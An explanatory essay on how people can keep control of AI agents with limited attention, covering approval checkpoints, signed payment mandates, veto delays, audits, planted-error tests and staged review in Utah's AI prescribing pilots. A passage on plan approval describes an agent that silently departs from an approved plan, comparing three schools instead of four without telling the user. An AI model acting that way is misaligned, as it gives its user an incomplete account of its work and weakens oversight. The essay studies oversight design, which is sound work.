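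This position can ask too much of people. Many parents send their children to the nearest school without much thought, and few would accuse them of abdicating their responsibility. A mother who works nights might do more for her daughter by letting software compare the schools and spending the time saved with her. Making a decision oneself doesn't guarantee thought, since someone who votes for a motion without reading it has approved it only in name.

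### Where the positions agree and where they part

On any of these views, the woman must at least have handed over the decision on purpose. She can't endorse a transfer of power, or accept responsibility for it, if she doesn't know it happened. She mainly needs to know what the agent may do, how it chooses, who profits from its choices and how to stop it. That information could fit on a page, and she may be competent to judge it even if she can't judge an insurance contract. She must also have been free to refuse. If every insurer dealt only with agents, her agreement to use one would mean little.

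She also has to be able to withdraw while it still makes a difference, and to find out when she has reason to. Dworkin's account supports this because people's considered wishes change, so she may now reject a delegation she endorsed last year. Pettit's supports it because otherwise she would depend on the company's goodwill. Someone who thinks parents should choose schools in person can still accept these terms for insurance. The insurance renewal would meet them if the agent told her about the new policy in time to cancel it, but the vote would not if she heard about the garden only after the result.

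Her consent can't settle what she owes other people. Her daughter has to attend the school, and her neighbours could lose their garden to a vote that nobody thought about.

The right to withdraw becomes controversial when people want protection from their own later choices. A recovering gambler might tell his agent to block payments to betting sites and to ignore him if he begs. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit regard such rules as a common defence against temptation, and the block works only if he can't lift it on impulse. Dworkin's account gives a reason to enforce it, since the gambler's considered wish is to resist the craving. The medical rule gives a reason to let him lift it, because a capable patient's latest refusal overrides her earlier consent. For Pettit, much would depend on whether the block gave anyone discretion over him. A block that ends automatically after six months need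 not give anyone that discretion, but a company that decides when he is well enough to gamble would have considerable power over him.

The positions also differ on an agent that does everything well. Suppose it chooses the school the woman would have chosen, votes as she would have voted, and is easy for her to overrule. If she set it up after careful thought and nobody else can misuse it, Dworkin's and Pettit's accounts give her little reason to object. Someone who thinks a parent should take part in choosing her child's school would still object, however accurate the agent was.

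## Which arrangements keep control with little attention?

The woman could have stopped her agent from voting to sell the shared garden if it had told her two days beforehand. Reading that message would have taken her little time. Arrangements that save attention mostly work by bringing people the few decisions that matter, as the message would have done, or by keeping the rest from doing lasting harm until someone looks. They tend to fail when they rely on somebody noticing a problem and nobody does.

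### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Suppose a decision is wrong with probability *p*. Undoing the mistake costs *R*, living with it costs *K*, and somebody notices in time to undo it with probability *g*. If nobody reviews the decision beforehand, the expected harm is

*p*[*gR* + (1 − *g*)*K*].

Suppose the shopping agent orders the wrong shoes one time in twenty. Returning them costs $10, keeping them wastes $100, and the woman notices the mistake 95% of the time. The expected harm is about 73 cents an order, so she shouldn't spend a minute checking each one. Suppose the email agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person one time in a thousand, doing $20,000 of harm that nobody can undo. The expected harm is $20 an email, so preventing this mistake is worth nearly thirty times as much, even though it is fifty times rarer.

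Software can apply a sorting rule without relying on the AI model's judgement. Reid and colleagues describe the "harness", the program around a language model that turns its output into actions, and say it can include approval checkpoints. A checkpoint might hold every payment above $200 and every message to a new recipient for approval.

Whoever writes a sorter's rule gains power. For example, a company that earns commission on insurance could classify renewals as routine. Someone has to write the rule, but the woman can limit that power by insisting on criteria she can check herself, such as the amount, the recipient and the time allowed for cancelling, rather than a secret risk score. Someone independent of the company can also examine a random sample of the decisions classified as routine to check whether the rule has misclassified serious ones.

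Sorting doesn't catch decisions that are harmful only in combination, such as sharing separate facts that together would help a burglar. A limit on the monthly total can catch some of these.

### Approving plans

Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving each of its steps might take fifty. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read at least some of them. But the agent may depart from the plan after it is approved. For example, an agent that planned to compare four schools may find one school's website down and compare only three without telling the user. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

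One remedy is to make the agent stop when it departs from the plan, which requires something other than the agent to detect the departure. If the plan is in ordinary prose, detecting a departure takes judgement, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes by inferring too much from vague requests. Ordinary code can detect departures when the plan consists of precise conditions, such as a price and a date.

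### Permission with a limit and an expiry date

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by AI agents, uses conditions of this kind. A user who wants concert tickets may be asleep when they go on sale. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would then work as follows:

1. Her shopping agent drafts an "open mandate", a list of conditions that the purchase has to meet.
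2. She reads the conditions on a trusted screen and approves them, which produces a mandate with her cryptographic signature. Ordinary code must run this screen, not a language model.
3. The mandate contains the agent's public key, which ties the permission to that agent. It should expire as soon as the task allows.
4. When the agent finds tickets, the merchant signs a description of the exact order, and the agent signs a "closed mandate" for it.
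5. The merchant and the provider of her payment details check the order against her conditions. If it breaks one, they refuse it.

The agent can't use one permission for several purchases, because it is allowed to present another mandate only after a rejection. If the user is at her phone, she can approve the exact order instead.

A mandate can limit the damage an agent does and set an end date, while a programmer who lets an agent run any "python" command has done neither. If the woman has ten active mandates with a $500 limit on each, she can lose at most $5,000 through them, however badly the agent chooses.

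The agent can still choose badly within those limits. A sample mandate from an earlier version of AP2 requests "some cool red shoes in my size", requires them to be refundable and sets an expiry time, but names no merchant or maximum price. A third-party guide, Open Experiments' *AP2 Integration*, gives the example of tickets "under $500, close to stage" from one named seller. Code can easily check the price, but not whether a seat is close enough to the stage. An agent that favours whatever the seller lists first could spend $499 on a poor seat and still satisfy every condition that code can check.

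In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user and the merchant agreed to. They help the user if the agent exceeded its permission, but if she signed without reading, they give the merchant cryptographic proof of an approval she gave only in name. AP2's specification describes a design rather than a trial, so it provides no evidence that people read mandates more carefully than permission prompts. People who have to sign a mandate for every cup of coffee probably won't read them any more carefully.

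### Delays with a right of veto

A delay lets people save their attention for objections. After someone approves a decision, software holds it for a fixed period, then it takes effect unless a person with a veto stops it. DAOs call this a timelock. At Compound, the delay left time to cancel Proposal 289 after it had passed.

An arrangement that counts silence as agreement protects people only if someone is watching. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost about $180 million in April 2022 when an attacker used a malicious proposal to take its funds. Anyone could have read the proposal during the day before the attack. The attacker then borrowed enough votes to pass it, holding them for only a few seconds, and it took effect at once.

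If each of *n* members independently has a probability *q* of reading a proposal during the delay, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 1,000 members each have an independent 0.1% chance of looking at a proposal, the chance that at least one does is only 63%. It may be even lower if members rely on one another to look. One person who looks 95% of the time is a better safeguard than all 1,000 members, so a veto period needs a named watcher with the time and pay to review proposals. An AI steward of the kind Buterin proposed could help by alerting the watcher to unusual proposals, though it might miss the same ones as every other copy of its model.

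The watcher gains power too, because she can block good proposals as well as bad ones. She gains less if her veto only sends a proposal back for another vote. Delay also holds up urgent repairs, which is one reason Arbitrum has its Security Council.

At home, the agent could send the woman a message every Sunday listing what it will do that week unless she objects. This would have saved the garden. The message would stop working if the list grew to eighty items.

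### Delegations that lapse

Cardano's delegators hardly ever switched representatives. If delegations expired after a year, a member who had forgotten hers would stop lending her votes to that representative. Even a person with tokens in twenty DAOs would have only twenty renewals a year, which would take less than two hours at five minutes each.

Members can come to click the renewal button as automatically as any other. A summary of the delegate's votes beside the button would at least show them specific decisions they might object to.

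Lapsing can also remove too many votes at once. At Uniswap, average turnout was 4.6% of all tokens, and a result needs 4% to count. Losing 13% of those votes would have left a typical proposal with barely enough to count. Spreading the expiry dates over the year would make the loss less sudden but no smaller in total. Fewer people may respond to a renewal notice than responded to ENS when it was giving away free tokens.

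### Easy reversal

People need much less foresight if they can undo what an agent has done. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files, and a shopping agent can be limited to sellers that accept returns, as in the sample mandate for red shoes. Being able to undo actions lowers *R* in the formula for expected harm, but it helps little when *g* is low, because someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone.

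Suppose a shop accepts returns for 14 days and the woman reads her agent's summary every 30 days. If purchases are spread evenly over the month, more than half are too old to return when she sees them. A weekly summary leaves her at least a week to return anything on it. The designer of the summary should therefore base its timing on the shortest deadline for any item it lists.

Some acts can't be undone. The woman can't make a stranger forget a file, for example. An agent can also make many changes that are each reversible but hard to reverse together, because later work depends on them.

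### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some decisions still need a person's full attention, and for these it matters when the person sees the AI's decision. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to stop people from accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking. In an online experiment with 199 people, a simulated AI suggested how to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, while others had to request it or wait for it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The benefit was also greater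 for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably not the ones who most need help.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a different drawback among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first seems to make people more independent, which is useful only if their own judgement is good.

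Recording your own answer before seeing the AI's takes as long as doing the job without AI, so an organisation could reserve it for serious decisions, or for one routine case in twenty. Those cases would show how often people agree with the AI when it hasn't influenced them, and would keep reviewers in practice. The method works poorly for approving shell commands, because a user who can't read the command has no answer of her own to record. She could at least say beforehand which files she expects the agent to read or change.

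### How airports test their reviewers

Airports have a good way to check whether screeners are really examining bags. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a screener gets a message when she finds a planted image, when she misses one by not responding within a set time, and when she raises an alarm on a bag without one. Schwaninger and Wales trace the technique's principles to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

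Planting test threats in bags shows how often screeners detect threats under working conditions, since they don't know which bags are tests. It also makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback, a combination that helped people find rare targets in Wolfe's laboratory. An insurer could plant unsound denials in the same way, provided it intercepted them before the letters went out.

One difficulty is that it takes many tests to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. A small office could pool the results of several reviewers, but then it wouldn't know who needs help.

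Planted images can also look artificial, so a good score may partly reflect skill at spotting fakes. People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Lavender's reviewers would have done well on a test that planted only women listed by mistake, but their score would not have shown whether they could catch other errors.

A test should also record false alarms and what happens after the reviewer objects. Faas and colleagues, citing earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, list four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, self-control (which exhaustion can weaken, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Planted errors show whether she notices mistakes. A manager could check whether she has the power to intervene by counting how many of her refusals somebody later overturned and finding out why.

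### Time per decision and limits on workload

Review time is easier to measure than detection. A very short time, like Cigna's, shows that nobody read the file, but a long one doesn't prove that anyone did, because a reviewer can open the file and walk away. An organisation that rewards long review times will probably get more files left open unread.

Limiting the workload reduces the overload itself. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. It adds that little is known about how performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer sessions practical. The limit is therefore more a precaution than a measured optimum. A study summarised by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, gives it some support. When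 workload was high, the share of planted threats that screeners detected fell by 2% after ten minutes, then declined faster as the shift went on.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar rotation for people who oversee AI agents. But an organization that limits how many decisions a reviewer handles must also decide what happens to the rest. If a reviewer may handle 40 cases a day and 400 arrive, the other 360 must wait, fail or go through unreviewed. Any that go through should be recorded as unreviewed. Cigna would have been more honest if it had told patients that no doctor had looked at their claims, instead of sending letters with a doctor's signature, and more patients might have appealed.

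### How many decisions to audit

Planted errors measure the reviewers. To learn how many real errors get through, somebody has to go back over real decisions. If a share *p* of them is wrong and the auditor recognises a share *d* of the errors she sees, a random sample of *n* has a 95% chance of revealing at least one error if

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pd*).

If 2% of decisions are wrong and she recognises every error, she has to check 149 decisions. If she recognises only 80% of them, she has to check 186, which takes 9.3 hours at three minutes each.

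Once the total number of decisions is large, it hardly affects how many she needs to check. Checking 149 is enough for 40,000 decisions or for four million, so auditing takes far less work than reviewing everything. (For a single batch of 400 with exactly eight errors, 124 would be enough.) If she recognises every error and finds none among the 149, she can be 95% confident that less than about 2% of all the decisions are wrong.

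Random audits are poor at finding rare, grave errors. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, an auditor who recognizes every disaster she checks would need to check almost 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of finding one. At three minutes per decision, that would take about 1,500 hours. A sample of 186 decisions would have less than a 2% chance of including one. The audit's error count also gives a misspelt name the same weight as serious harm to a patient.

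She can do better by combining the audit with sorting. Suppose an office makes 40,000 decisions a month, of which 100 could do serious harm. Checking all of those and a random 186 of the rest takes 14.3 hours. The random checks may also uncover serious decisions that the sorter misclassified as minor.

An audit also comes after the decision, so it can improve later decisions but can help patients already affected by a mistake only if someone can still correct it.

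### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot that combines several of these arrangements. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to adults who have never seen a doctor about it. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only among preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The state and the company thus limited the system's decisions according to the stakes before any patient signed up.

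Human review loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company describes two doctors reviewing independently in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a monthly 10% sample in the third, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

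Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and change the system. Utah is moving from real-time to systemic oversight in stages. The company says that before each new stage, the AI must agree with doctors 95% of the time, no patient may have suffered serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

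These thresholds are weaker than they sound. If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.5% if none of 600 does. That is probably good enough for acne cream, because there are strong independent reasons to expect serious harm to be rare, but it would be much less reassuring for heart medication.

Seeing the AI's prescription first may also make doctors more likely to agree with it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that rate doesn't show how many would have chosen the same treatment unprompted.

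A 10% sample is also an odd target, since an audit's ability to detect errors depends on the number of cases checked, not the percentage. If the AI writes 500 prescriptions a month and 2% are wrong, a sample of 50 has only a 64% chance of including a wrong one. A 95% chance requires a sample of 149, which would be a tenth of the total only if the company wrote about 1,490 prescriptions a month. Reviewing every reported side effect as well is sensible because it looks for serious cases that a random sample would miss, though it relies on patients to report them.

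The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the state's permission to twelve months unless the parties extend it, and they can change the safety protocol only in a signed document. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system also needs federal approval as a medical device, which a state can't waive.

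An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. When a letter urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Staged review gives critics time to object while mistakes are still easy to stop, but the officials' reassurance holds only until the next stage begins.

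### STOC's limits on submissions

While Utah is reducing the review each decision gets, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to limit what reaches its reviewers. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules for the 2027 conference, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, and each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and name their authors, whereas STOC used double-blind review in 2026.

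The rules put some of the work back on authors. A program can write a fifth paper almost as easily as the first, but an author still has to learn what each one contains before explaining it on camera. Making authors' names public puts their reputations at risk if a paper is nonsense, but it also makes it easier for a hurried reviewer to judge the author instead of the proof, which Naito feared overloaded reviewers would do.

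In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. There might have been more without the rules, but a limit per author doesn't cap the total. If 3,000 people wrote papers in groups of three, a limit of five submissions each would still allow 5,000 papers. To be sure of protecting its reviewers, a conference would have to cap the total and reject some papers unread, by lottery or some other rule. Authors would hate that, although it might be fairer than pretending to read every paper.

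### Will competition remove the friction?

Participants disliked the designs that made them think, and a company can expect to win customers from competitors whose products demand more thought. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about competition applies to every design that slows people down.

Companies have much less reason to drop some of these arrangements than others. Users barely notice an expiry date, a random audit or an undo button until they need one, so a company loses few customers by including them. Merchants also want signed mandates, because the records protect them in disputes. Companies are more likely to drop arrangements that make users judge for themselves before seeing the AI's answer or wait out a delay, because users notice the inconvenience every time and the benefit hardly ever.

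Rules that apply to all competitors can protect the vulnerable arrangements. European Union airports are not allowed to keep screeners at the X-ray machine for an hour, so none can legally gain an advantage over another by doing so. A ban on disclaiming liability, like Utah's, also makes checking more likely to be worthwhile. But a company under pressure may keep the checking procedure and cut the time allowed for it. Publishing detection rates would make that harder to hide.

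Most organisations will need several arrangements, because their decisions differ in how much harm they can cause and how long people have to undo it.

| Kind of decision | Suitable device | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Many small, reversible acts, such as filing email | Let the software act, with easy reversal and a random audit | Someone reads a summary before the time to undo runs out |
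| Routine purchases | Signed permission with a scope, a spending limit and an expiry date | Conditions that code can check |
| A long task with many steps, such as changing a program | Approval of the plan | A stop when the work departs from the plan |
| Group decisions that can wait, such as a DAO's spending | Delay with a right of veto | A named person who watches |
| Continuing representation, such as a voting delegate | Delegation that lapses | A record to read at renewal, and enough votes left if many lapse |
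| Rare, grave acts that nobody can undo | Full review by a person who judges before seeing the AI's answer | Limited workload and regular tests with planted errors |
| Decisions by a new AI system with an unknown error rate | Review that loosens in stages | Enough cases at each stage to justify the next |
| Submissions that outnumber the reviewers | A limit on the total inflow | A fair way to choose what gets in |
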